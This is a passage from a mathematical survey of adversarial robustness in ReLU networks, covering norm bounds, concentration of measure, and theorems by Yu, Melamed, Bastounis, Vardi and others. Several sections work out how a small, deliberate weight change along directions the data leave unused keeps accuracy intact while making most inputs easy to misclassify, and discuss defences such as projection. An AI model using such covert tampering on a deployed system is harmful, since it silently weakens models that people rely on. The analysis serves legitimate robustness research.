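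Two standard facts explain the difference, and *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses both to analyse training. First, a random matrix with n₁ rows, n columns and independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation τ has a spectral norm of about τ(√n₁ + √n), which for W₁ is 0.01 × (14.1 + 100) = 1.14. Second, a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single vector, has equal spectral and Frobenius norms. The aligned change γ s vᵀ is rank-one, so both of its norms are 0.001 × √200 × √10,000 = 1.41.

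The aligned change has the largest spectral norm possible for its Frobenius norm. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the Frobenius norm lies between the spectral norm and √r times the spectral norm, where r is the rank. For the aligned change, the two norms are equal. W₁ has rank 200 and a Frobenius norm of 14.1, so its spectral norm must be at least 1, and it is close to that minimum.

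Suppose the weight change has a spectral norm of at most 0.114, which is 10% of that of W₁, and must still leave the output at x₀ unchanged. The input change has length 3, so the interaction term, a vector of 200 shifts, has length at most 0.114 × 3 = 0.34. It could shift one hidden unit by 0.34 and leave the others unchanged, or shift all 200 by 0.024. The worst combination puts larger shifts on the units with larger gᵢ and lowers the margin by about 0.11. The worst input change alone lowers it by about 0.76, so together they leave a margin of about 0.13 and the label does not change. Changing the label would take a weight change with a spectral norm at least 22% of that of W₁.

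A spectral-norm bound removes the advantage of a wide hidden layer but not the growth with input dimension, since the input change still has length ε√n. Under an entrywise bound, the weight change can push every unit by the full amount, however many there are. A spectral bound fixes the total push across the units, so the push per unit falls like 1/√n₁.

Yang and colleagues argue that the spectral norm is the better measure of distance between weight matrices, because the changes training makes are aligned. One step of gradient descent on a single example changes W₁ by a rank-one matrix whose rows are multiples of that example. The construction has the same form, with v in place of the example. A change with a large spectral norm is therefore not in itself a sign of tampering, and Yang and colleagues recommend that training updates have spectral norms of the same order as those of the weights.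 An entrywise bound suits a process that alters each weight separately, such as rounding, but rounding errors would have to line up across two million weights to have the same effect as the aligned change.

The norm for the input matters in a similar way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel constant, so the Euclidean length of the change grows like √n. If the length must instead stay below a fixed L, the interaction term for one unit is at most γ√n · L = ρσL, which does not depend on n. A change of length 3 would shift each unit by up to 0.3, whether there are 100 inputs or 10,000. With 100 inputs, however, a shift of 0.3 requires changing every pixel by 0.3, which is easy to see. Since the length of the image grows like √n, a change of fixed length becomes less conspicuous as the dimension rises.

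### Concentration of measure

Much of the literature explains adversarial inputs by concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains half of it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally using the concentration function α(r), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than distance r from a set whose own probability is at least 1/2.

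For points spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, α(r) is at most e^(−πr²) in any dimension, which is about 0.04 at r = 1. Such a cube in 10,000 dimensions has a diagonal of length 100, but at least about 96% of its volume lies within distance 1 of any set that fills half of it.

By concentration of measure, most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. Two random directions in n dimensions are therefore nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 1/√n. This is why the random rows in the example barely overlap and a random weight change barely interacts with a given input change. In 10,000 dimensions, a random row has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing even 5% of the aligned shift.

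The argument so far concerns the weights, applies at a single input x₀ and assumes nothing about the data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) instead applies concentration to the data distribution, and shows that this distribution alone can make nearby errors unavoidable. The two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. For any classifier that is correct on a share p of the inner sphere, the paper proves that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.1.

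The proof relies on errors being furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. In high dimension, even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a ReLU network in 500 dimensions that made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18, although the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

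This explanation does not fit real images well. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. They also trained a convolutional network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the data would therefore have allowed a much more robust classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object more generally that higher resolution makes neighbouring pixels more correlated, which should make classification easier. They conclude that one should look for the fault in the classifier rather than in the images.

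The theorems require each class to spread fairly evenly over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the volume of a box around each class, written as e^(−λn), for three image collections at several resolutions. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. When classes occupy such small volumes, the theorems' lower bound on the probability of an adversarial input drops below zero and is therefore uninformative.

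Yet the networks became more vulnerable at higher resolution. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images. If a change of fixed Euclidean length were enough at every resolution, as the √n scaling implies, the factor would be 39, the ratio of the input dimensions. The trend is in the predicted direction but weaker than predicted. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the networks' architecture.

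In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) study linear classifiers, assuming that the true label depends on the input only through its component along one direction. They call an input change consistent if it leaves that component unchanged and so cannot alter the true label. Such a change can fool the classifier only through the part of the learned weights that is orthogonal to the true direction. Some consistent change of Euclidean length at most ε fools the classifier exactly when ε times the length of that orthogonal part is at least the absolute value of the classifier's score.

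In high dimension, small input changes can flip many classifications even when the learned weights have only a small part orthogonal to the true direction. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a typical length of 1, and the learned weights are 8 degrees away from the true direction. According to the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, consistent changes of length 0.1 can then flip the classification of about 11% of inputs in 100 dimensions and about 84% in 10,000.

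The weight change in the two-input network turns the margin from s into s − 1.9t. If the true class depends only on s, this gives the margin an orthogonal part that it didn't have before.

Vulnerability also depends on how the data are spread. Vilucchio and colleagues compared classifiers that were equally well aligned with the true direction, on data that vary much more in some directions than others. Classifiers were more vulnerable when the part of their weights orthogonal to the true direction lay in directions where the data vary little. Weights in those directions barely affect the scores of ordinary inputs, but they can have their full effect when an input is deliberately changed along them.

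## Making a whole dataset fragile through directions the data do not use

Changing the weights along a direction the data do not use has no effect on the network's output on the data, however large the change. Yu and colleagues use such directions in Theorem 4.2 to make a whole dataset fragile, as Theorem 4.1 does for one input.

The network again has n inputs and one hidden layer of n₁ ReLU units, and now has m classes. Conditions C1 to C3 must hold with the same constants at every normal input, and there is also a new condition.

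- C4: The dimension of the set of normal inputs is lower than n − m.

If ε is smaller than a and

n₁ > 2A / (min{εγ/m, b} · c · η),

then some weight perturbation of at most γ per entry leaves the accuracy at least as high as before, and a randomly drawn input has a misclassified neighbour within ε with a probability of at least one half.

C1 is now harder to satisfy because the constant A must exceed the lead of the correct class near every input. The most confidently classified image therefore determines the width required for the whole dataset.

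### One direction per class

C4 provides m vectors v₁, …, v_m of length 1 that are orthogonal to the data and to each other, one for each class. The proof takes the next class in the list as the rival of class l, and the first class as the rival of the last. Let s_l be the list of signs that hurt class l against its rival, as in the single-input proof. The weight change is

Δ = (γ/m)(s₁v₁ᵀ + … + s_m v_mᵀ).

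Dividing by m keeps every entry within γ. For any input x in the data, each product v_l·x is zero, so Δx = 0 and no score changes. At the point x + εv_l, the orthogonality removes all but one of the terms, which leaves

Δ(x + εv_l) = (εγ/m) s_l.

Every hidden unit shifts by εγ/m in the direction that hurts class l, and the rest of the argument is the same as for one input. (The printed proof gives s_l the opposite sign, which would help the correct class. Reversing it repairs the proof.)

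### Where the one half comes from

The single-input proof replaces v by −v, and so reverses the weight change, if too many active units switch off at x₀ + εv. All images in a class must share one weight change, and therefore one sign. For each image, at least one of the two signs works, so one sign works for at least half of the class. The proof uses that sign, chosen separately for each class.

One half of the dataset is therefore a worst case. If W₁ has no weight along v, the hidden units have the same values at x + εv and x − εv as at x. Both signs then work for every image, so the theorem covers the entire dataset.

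The guarantee is weaker when the original network is less robust. Yu and colleagues derive a lower bound of 1 − 0.5/θ on the adversarial rate, where θ is the original adversarial accuracy. This bound is one half when θ = 1 and negative when θ is below one half. The two image classifiers in their experiments had adversarial accuracies of 45% and 49%. More than half of the inputs already had a misclassified neighbour, so even a guarantee of one half would add nothing.

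### Recovering the lost factor

The shift per hidden unit is εγ/m, compared with at least εγ(n − 1) for a single input. The factor n − 1 disappears because the vectors have length 1. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels has entries of 0.01, so the entries of the input change and the weight change are only a hundredth as large as the max norm allows.

Longer vectors recover much of this. We derived the following extension ourselves; it is not a result of Yu and colleagues. If the unused directions form a k-dimensional space, then that space contains a vector v whose entries all have absolute value at most 1, and at least k of them have absolute value exactly 1.

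To construct it, we start from v = 0. While fewer than k entries have size 1, the space contains a nonzero direction that is zero at all of those entries, because fewer than k linear conditions cannot rule out every nonzero direction in a k-dimensional space. We move v along this direction until another entry reaches size 1. The entries that already have size 1 do not change, so repeating the step produces at least k of them.

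The squared length of v is then at least k. Lemma 6.1 is the case k = n − 1. With m classes, each new vector must also be orthogonal to the earlier ones, which costs one dimension each time, so the last vector has a squared length of at least k − m + 1. The required width becomes

n₁ > 2A / (min{εγ(k − m + 1)/m, b} · c · η).

With two classes, a single vector is enough. The signs that lower class A's score relative to B's are the opposite of those that lower B's relative to A's, so the same weight change makes images of class A fragile to adding εv and images of class B fragile to subtracting it. The two-input network worked this way, with the t-axis as v. Ten classes can be split into five pairs of rivals, which takes five vectors instead of ten.

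The table uses the constants from the earlier worked example (n = 10,000, two classes, ε = 0.03, γ = 0.001, A = 1, b = 0.5, c = 0.01, η = 1) and assumes that half of the dimensions are unused.

| Construction | Shift per hidden unit | Hidden units required |
|---|---|---|
| One input, Theorem 4.1 | 0.3 | 667 |
| Whole dataset, Theorem 4.2 as stated | 0.000015 | 13 million |
| Whole dataset, one long vector per class | 0.075 | 2,667 |
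| Whole dataset, one long vector for both classes | 0.15 | 1,333 |

The factor k has an empirical parallel in ordinary input attacks. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that could change only a random subset of the input's entries. Under a max-norm bound, an attack's success depended on ε multiplied by the share of entries it could change. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the success curves for different shares nearly coincided when plotted against this product. The experiment did not alter the networks, so it supports the scaling of the input change but not the construction itself.

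### Do real data leave directions unused?

Yu and colleagues say that MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) clearly satisfy C4, but they give no calculation, and whether the datasets satisfy it depends on what "dimension" means. The proof needs vectors that are orthogonal to every input, and these exist only if the linear span of the data is small. Data can lie on a low-dimensional curved surface and still have a large span. For example, if an image of 100 by 100 pixels is black except for one white pixel, two numbers describe it, the row and the column of that pixel. Yet all such images together span all 10,000 dimensions and leave no direction unused.

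Most published estimates give the dimension of a curved surface. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports dimensions far below the number of pixels for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, and *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) puts MNIST and CIFAR-10 below 40. The estimates vary widely between methods, and *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) lists values for MNIST from about 13 to 706. Even a reliable estimate of this kind would not settle C4.

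MNIST satisfies C4's requirement that the data span fewer than 774 dimensions. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) notes that 65 of MNIST's 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, so the data span at most 719 dimensions.

These 65 pixels are of little use to an attacker, however. They are always black, so the attacker can only brighten them if the image is to stay valid, and can't choose between v and −v. With ten classes, each class then needs its own group of six or seven pixels. The shift per unit is about 6εγ, compared with 783εγ for a single input under Theorem 4.1.

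The claim is probably false for CIFAR-10. The dataset has 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. Rounding each number to one of 256 levels adds small irregular errors in every direction, so the images probably span the whole space. A small sample can be misleading, since any 500 images leave at least 2,572 directions unused. But C4 concerns the whole distribution, and a new image will usually have some component along those directions.

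CIFAR-10 has many directions in which the data barely vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 directions do in MNIST. *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (2025) shows that a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images is much more concentrated in a few directions than random data of the same size.

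The construction works almost as well with a direction that the data barely use as with one they do not use at all. On an unmodified image x, it shifts each hidden unit by γ|v·x|. This side effect is small compared with the intended shift of about εγ‖v‖² when |v·x| is much smaller than ε‖v‖².

We can estimate the ratio for CIFAR-10. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the total variance is about 190. The remaining 5% is spread over 2,856 directions, so an image has a typical component of about 0.06 along each. A vector v from the space of these directions, chosen as above and also orthogonal to the average image, has a length of at least 53. For ε = 8/255, the typical side effect is then about 3.5% of the intended effect. A weight change just strong enough to remove a margin of 1 would typically move the margin of an unmodified image by a few hundredths. Some images near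 the boundary would change label, so accuracy would no longer stay exactly the same as in Theorem 4.2, but it would hardly drop.

### Weights that training leaves in place

Melamed and colleagues proved that ordinary training leaves weights along the unused directions even when nobody adds them deliberately. Their network has one hidden layer, no biases and a single output N(x), whose sign is the label and whose size acts as the margin. The first-layer weights start as Gaussian random numbers with the standard variance of 1/n. The output weights are fixed at ±1/√n₁ with random signs, and gradient descent trains only the first layer.

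The proof starts from the fact that the gradient for one hidden unit and one training example is a multiple of that example. Each training step therefore changes the rows of W₁ only within the span of the data, and their components along unused directions keep their random initial values. (*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reuses this fact to analyse a different attack.) The unchanged components affect the output as soon as an input moves off the data's subspace.

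Let k be the number of unused dimensions and p the share of hidden units that are active at an input in the data's subspace. The first theorem of Melamed and colleagues states that the slope of N along the unused directions, measured in Euclidean length, is at least

√(pk/2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−k/16) over the initial weights. If half of the units are active and half of the dimensions are unused, the bound is 0.35, and the typical slope is 0.5. For an output of 1, this suggests that an input change of length 2 flips the label. Over 10,000 pixels, that is about 0.02 per pixel.

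A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label flips, because units may switch on or off along the way. The second theorem deals with this. It uses the sum of the rows' components along the unused directions, each multiplied by the sign of its unit's output weight. Moving the input against this sum lowers the output. Each row overlaps with its own contribution to the sum by about k/n, while its overlap with all the other contributions is random and only about √(kn₁)/n. When k is much larger than n₁, every unit therefore moves the harmful way. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, with the sign reversed for the other label, and only the necessary length varies. With q as the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label, the length is at most

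8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (n₁/q) · √(n/k).

The constants in the bound are loose. If half of the dimensions are unused and q is a quarter of the hidden units, the bound is 64 times the output, while an estimate from the slope is about twice the output. The theorem also requires k to be at least 32(n₁ − 1)log(n₁²n). A network with 10,000 inputs can therefore have at most 21 hidden units, however many directions are unused. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

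They also argue that the input change is small compared with the input. Training effectively stops once the smallest margin in the training set reaches about log²(n), while the length of an input with entries of size 1 is √n. For very large n, log²(n) is much smaller than √n, but at n = 10,000 they are about 85 and 100.

Experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger than these bounds guarantee. In the simplest one, they trained every layer of a network with 100 hidden units on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. The decision boundary ran close to the line, so a small step away from it changed the label. A five-layer network behaved the same way. They also projected MNIST images onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them, and attacked 200 random points. The projection guarantees 752 unused dimensions, so the experiment does not show how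 much of the fragility of a network trained on ordinary MNIST comes from unused dimensions. They pose as an open problem whether similar theorems hold for data on curved surfaces.

The leftover weights also affect two earlier estimates. The first was that a weight change of relative size ρ multiplies the slope by about 1 + ρ√n₁, assuming that training does not align the rows of W₁. Training cannot align them along unused directions, so the factor of 2.4 for a 10% change and 200 active units holds there. The second was the fraction of inputs affected, which is one half in Theorem 4.2. In the worked example, random leftover weights of size 0.01 move a typical hidden unit by at most about 0.03 between x and x + εv, and the most extreme of 200 units by only about 0.1. Units with a value of 0.5 stay active for either sign, so the weight change affects nearly all inputs rather than half.

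### Two remedies, and a change made after training

Melamed and colleagues propose two ways to shrink the leftover weights. One is to start with smaller weights. If the initial standard deviation is 1/(n√2) instead of 1/√n, the slope along the unused directions is at most 1/√n with high probability, so flipping an output of order 1 takes an input change about as long as the input. For n = 10,000, these initial weights are 141 times smaller than usual. Starting with smaller weights may slow training. In an experiment with four data points in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a network with small initial weights fitted the data more slowly than one with large initial weights and regularisation.

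The other remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. The data do not affect the leftover weights during training, so only the penalty changes them, multiplying them by 1 − λ × (step size) at every step. With a step size of 0.02 and λ = 0.005, as in one of the experiments, shrinking them by a factor of 141 would take about 50,000 steps.

In the experiments, both remedies moved the decision boundary much further from the data along the unused directions. On the projected MNIST images, smaller initial weights also made unrestricted attacks harder but barely affected attacks within the data's subspace.

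Neither remedy would stop a deliberate change made after training, because the interaction term depends on the weights that someone adds along v, not on those already there. Removing the leftover weights simplifies the construction, because the hidden units then have the same values at x ± εv as at x. Suppose the network in the worked example has 5,000 unused dimensions and no weight along any of them. Then no input change along those directions, however large, can alter its output. But after a weight change of 0.001 per entry, an input change of just over 0.05 per pixel flips the label of x₀.

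Further training on the same data would not remove the added weights either, since their gradient is zero. L2 regularisation would shrink them at the same rate as leftover weights, but only if training continues after the change. Projecting each row of W₁ onto the span of the data is quicker, and it deletes everything along the unused directions without changing any output on the data. If the data have small components along the removed directions, the projection also discards a little information about ordinary images. The projection protects the network only if nobody can change the weights afterwards.

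## Accurate networks with similar weights and opposite robustness

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, constructed two networks directly, rather than starting from one network and changing its weights as in the earlier constructions. The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their biases, and both label every training and test point correctly. One is robust, but the other changes its answer on nearly half of the data after almost any input change, however small.

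### Data on the corners of a cube

All the data lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions. Class 1 consists of the 2ⁿ corners of the cube inscribed in the sphere, so every entry of a class 1 input is 1/√n or −1/√n. Class 0 inputs lie on the parts of the sphere outside a slightly larger cube, so each has at least one entry larger than (1 + ε)/√n in absolute value. Here ε sets the gap between the classes and is not a bound on the input change. The two classes are equally likely.

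One hidden layer is enough to check whether an input x lies in the cube. For each entry xᵢ, the fragile network has two units,

ReLU(xᵢ − 1/√n) and ReLU(−xᵢ − 1/√n),

which measure how far the entry goes beyond the cube on either side. The score is minus the sum of all 2n units. A hard threshold turns a score of zero into the label 1 and a negative score into the label 0. The robust network is the same except that it has (1 + ε/2)/√n in place of 1/√n, which puts its boundary halfway between the two cubes.

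With n = 100 and ε = 0.2, the corners have entries of ±0.1, and every class 0 input has an entry whose absolute value is above 0.12. The biases are −0.10 in the fragile network and −0.11 in the robust one. If each entry changes by less than 0.01, the corners' entries stay below 0.11 in absolute value and the large entry of a class 0 input stays above it, so the robust network keeps every label. This holds for any input change with a Euclidean length just under 0.01, and also for a change ten times as long that is spread equally over all 100 entries.

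In the fragile network, the corners lie exactly on the boundary. A small change to the corner with all entries equal to 0.1 keeps the label only if it raises none of the entries. In a random direction, each entry is as likely to rise as to fall, so the probability that all 100 fall is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. For other corners, the signs that keep the label are different, but the probability is the same. With n entries, a random change therefore flips a given corner's label with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, however small the change is. The same random change can also flip the labels of many corners at once. For a million class 1 points, the probability that any of them keeps its label is below 10⁻²⁴.

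The fragile points, described as "nearly half of the data", are the class 1 points in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average differs from its expected value, implies that class 1 makes up at least 1/2 − q of M data points with probability at least 1 − e^(−2q²M). With 10,000 points, at least 4,800 are fragile with a probability above 99.9%. The class 0 points are not fragile because they lie at least 0.02 from the fragile network's boundary.

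### How close are the two networks?

Bastounis and colleagues state that the two networks can be arbitrarily close. To show this, they multiply all the first-layer weights and biases by a positive number κ, after which the biases differ by

κε/(2√n).

This is 0.01 for κ = 1 and 0.00001 for κ = 0.001.

The statement is true, but κ only multiplies every score by the same factor, without changing any label. Relative to the fragile network's biases, the gap stays at ε/2 whatever the value of κ, which is 10% in the example. The robustness gained is also 10% of the size of an input entry. A smaller ε would reduce the relative gap and the robustness by the same factor.

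Rescaling can bring the weights of any two ReLU networks of the same architecture close together in this way, even those of a network and its opposite, which gives every input the other label. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that the robustness of the networks they study depends only on the direction of the parameter vector and not on its length. Min and Vidal (2024) point out in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that one can also multiply a single unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor without changing the function. The size of a weight change therefore means little unless it is compared with the size of the original weights.

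The cube also lacks the amplification of Theorem 4.1, where n small products add up in each hidden unit. Changing a bias by 0.01 moves one face of the cube by only 0.01. The two networks show that a network can be perfectly accurate on training and test data and still have no robustness, but not that a relatively tiny weight change can destroy a lot of robustness.

### Data on the boundary and a hard threshold

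The theorem holds for an uncountably large family of data distributions, but in the proof they differ only in class 0. All of them place class 1 on the same corners with the same probabilities, so the theorem is less general than the size of the family suggests. The fragility depends on this exact placement. If the fragile network's biases were −0.101 instead of −0.10, it would tolerate input changes of up to 0.001. Bastounis and colleagues also explain the fragility this way, saying that the training algorithm has to draw a boundary but has no information that the data lie on it.

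The theorem measures the loss after the hard threshold, so a corner with a score of zero counts as perfectly classified. Training normally uses a loss that depends on the score itself, such as the logistic loss. With the logistic loss, a score of zero means a 50% probability for each class and gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Both networks give every corner a score of zero, so neither minimises such a loss. For the fragile network, gradient descent on the logistic loss would begin by raising the output bias. An increase of 0.01 keeps all the labels correct and makes the network tolerate input changes of up to 0.001.

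The robust network is not robust in every sense either, because lowering its output bias by any amount makes it mislabel all of class 1.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that limiting the weights does not help, and neither does limiting the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the score, because multiplying the first layer by a small enough factor satisfies any such limit and leaves the labels unchanged. This is right for a limit used alone, but a limit combined with a minimum score does help. An input with a margin of at least 1 in a network whose slope is at most L has a robustness radius of at least 1/L. Rescaling does not get around this combined condition, since it shrinks the margin and the slope together, and the fragile network fails the condition at every scale. A penalty on squared parameters alone favours the fragile network, because at equal κ that network has smaller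 biases and therefore a smaller penalty.

Bastounis and colleagues see adversarial training as a possible remedy, but warn that checking the whole neighbourhood of every data point can take too much computation in high dimension. Checking the fragile network takes little computation, because a single random perturbation of a corner almost always reveals the problem.

### Robustness that fails on unseen data

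In part (iii) of the theorem, the same argument applies to the robust network. If all the corners move outwards from ±0.10 to ±0.11, they lie on that network's boundary, and it fails exactly as the fragile network did.

A subtler version moves only some of the corners. Let p be the probability that a random data point is one of the moved corners. A sample of M points contains no moved corners with probability (1 − p)^M, and the network is then robust at every point in the sample. The network is still unstable at the next random point with probability p. If 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ corners move, p is 1/2048, and a sample of 1,000 points misses all the moved corners 61% of the time.

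Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the network on a number of points exponential in n. But a sample needs to be that large only if the failures are exponentially rare. In any dimension, about 3/p points (roughly 6,100 in the example) are enough to include a moved corner with 95% probability. A certificate covers only the points checked, and a sample with no failures bounds the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero.

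### When a fixed architecture rules out robustness

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) constructed classification problems and proved that every accurate ReLU network with given dimensions is fragile on them, although a network with different dimensions is both accurate and robust.

The proof in the 2025 journal version uses inputs whose first entries follow a sequence such as 0.67, 0.40, 0.29, 0.22 and so on, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. The second entry is a tiny number δ when the label is 1 and zero when it is 0. A small network can compute the label by dividing the second entry by δ, but changing that entry by δ then flips the answer. A robust network has to fit the alternating labels using the first entry instead. With one hidden layer of n₁ units, the output along a line has at most n₁ + 1 straight pieces, so a network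 of fixed size cannot fit the alternating labels this way once there are enough points.

This result rules out more than the cube example does, because no weight change of any size can make an accurate network of the given architecture robust on such data. Adversarial training can gain robustness only by losing accuracy. The fragility also does not depend on high dimension, since two input dimensions are enough. However, the theorem guarantees only modest robustness for the larger network, with a radius that shrinks like the inverse fourth power of the number of data points.

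### Same directions, different biases

Vardi and colleagues give an example that answers the rescaling objection better than the cube. Their example has n images, each with a different single pixel lit to brightness √n. Half the images are labelled 1 and half −1. Each network has one hidden unit per image. That unit is connected only to the image's lit pixel, and its output weight equals the image's label. The sign of the network's output is the predicted label.

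The robust network has first-layer weights of 2/√n and biases of −1, while the fragile one has first-layer weights of 1/√n and no biases. In both networks, each image activates only its own unit and has a margin of 1.

In the robust network, the other units receive −1 and stay off until their pixels brighten by √n/2. No input change shorter than √n/2 flips a label. In the fragile network, the other units receive exactly zero, so any brightening switches them on. If the n/2 pixels belonging to the opposite class all brighten by 4/√n, their units each contribute 4/n, for a total of 2, and the margin falls from 1 to −1. This input change has length 2√2, about 2.8, whatever n is. For n = 10,000, the robust network tolerates changes of up to 50.

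The images again sit exactly on a threshold, but this time it is the hidden units' threshold rather than the decision boundary, so the margins are well above zero. The images also span the whole input space, so the effect does not require directions that the images leave unused.

To compare the two networks fairly, we can halve the robust network's first layer, which leaves its labels unchanged. For n = 10,000, both then have first-layer weights of 0.01, while their biases are −0.5 and 0. That is a large gap, but a much smaller one already has a strong effect. With biases of −b, the cheapest way to flip a label is to dim the image's own pixel and brighten j pixels of the other class, all by the same amount. The length of this change is

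√n (1 − b + jb) / √(j + 1),

and the best j, up to n/2, gives the values in the table. (The calculation for intermediate biases is ours and does not appear in the paper.)

| Bias of every hidden unit | Margin at each image | Shortest change that flips a label |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| −0.01 | 0.99 | 19.8 |
| −0.001 | 0.999 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Raising the biases from −0.001 to 0 cuts the robustness radius from 6.3 to 1.4, although the change is only a tenth of the size of a first-layer weight. Every image keeps its label, and every margin rises slightly. This small change has a large effect because it acts on many hidden units. Once the 5,000 opposing units are on, it adds 0.001 to each, or 5 in total, compared with a margin of 1. Rescaling a unit does not remove this gap, because its weight and bias scale together.

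### Which network does training reach?

Vardi and colleagues proved that training leads to fragile networks in settings like this one. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic or exponential loss. By a known theorem, once the loss is small enough that the network labels every training image correctly, the parameters grow without limit while their direction approaches a stationary point of a constrained problem. That problem is to minimise the sum of squared parameters while keeping every margin at 1 or more.

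In the example with n = 10,000, the squared first-layer weights and biases sum to 10,004 for the original robust network and to 1 for the fragile one, while the output weights are the same. Maximising the margin for a given parameter size therefore leads away from the robust solution, although in a linear classifier without a bias, maximising the margin this way would also maximise the distance to the boundary.

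The general theorem covers m nearly orthogonal images of length √n, with a fixed share of each label. For a network of any width, every stationary point of the problem has flip distances of at most order √(n/m). The same direction, the sum of the images each multiplied by its label's sign, can be used to flip every image. This direction depends only on the data, so it also works across different trained networks. For the same images, a network with one unit per image has flip distances of order √n.

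The proof applies only when m is at most about n/3, even if the images are exactly orthogonal, and at most roughly √n, up to a logarithmic factor, if they are random. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 inputs, Vardi and colleagues found the same fragility with as many as n^1.5 random images. Moving the images along a single direction, by much less than √n, still flipped the classification of every image whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the images had margins in that range. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, they trained the networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which is far lower than normal.

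*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √n. Trained networks classify new inputs well, but changing the inputs by a distance of order √(n/k) flips the classification of almost all of them. For a network with one unit per cluster, each with a negative bias that keeps it off for inputs from other clusters, flipping a classification takes a change of more than √n/8. Near a given input, this network's output depends on only one direction, whereas the trained network's output depends on the directions of all k clusters.

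The conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. With 10,000 inputs and noise of standard deviation 1 per entry, the assumption that Frei and colleagues make fails for any number of clusters. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and exactly orthogonal cluster centres, it can hold for at most 26 clusters.

Both results describe the limit of infinitely long training, which gradient descent can approach very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but its distance from 0 typically shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The convergence is slow because the boundary's position is the difference between the two biases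 divided by the difference between the two weights. The difference between the biases settles at a value fixed by the initial parameters, while the difference between the weights grows only logarithmically.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps instead of in the infinite limit. They used exactly orthogonal clusters, started from very small weights and trained only the first layer. Every hidden unit that favours a class learns approximately the average of that class's cluster centres. The network is almost perfectly accurate on new examples, but its accuracy drops to almost zero under input changes of order √(n/k). The proof requires n to be at least of order k¹⁰, or about ten billion input coordinates for ten clusters if the constant is 1. They still saw the averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 input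 coordinates.

A small weight change would not repair such a network, because with five clusters per class, the average of the centres is 63 degrees away from each centre. More detailed labels do help. When Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learned the individual centres and reached a robustness radius of order √n. They found a similar benefit with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten classes and then used for a two-class task had higher adversarial accuracy than networks trained directly on the two classes. The robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, since Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss.

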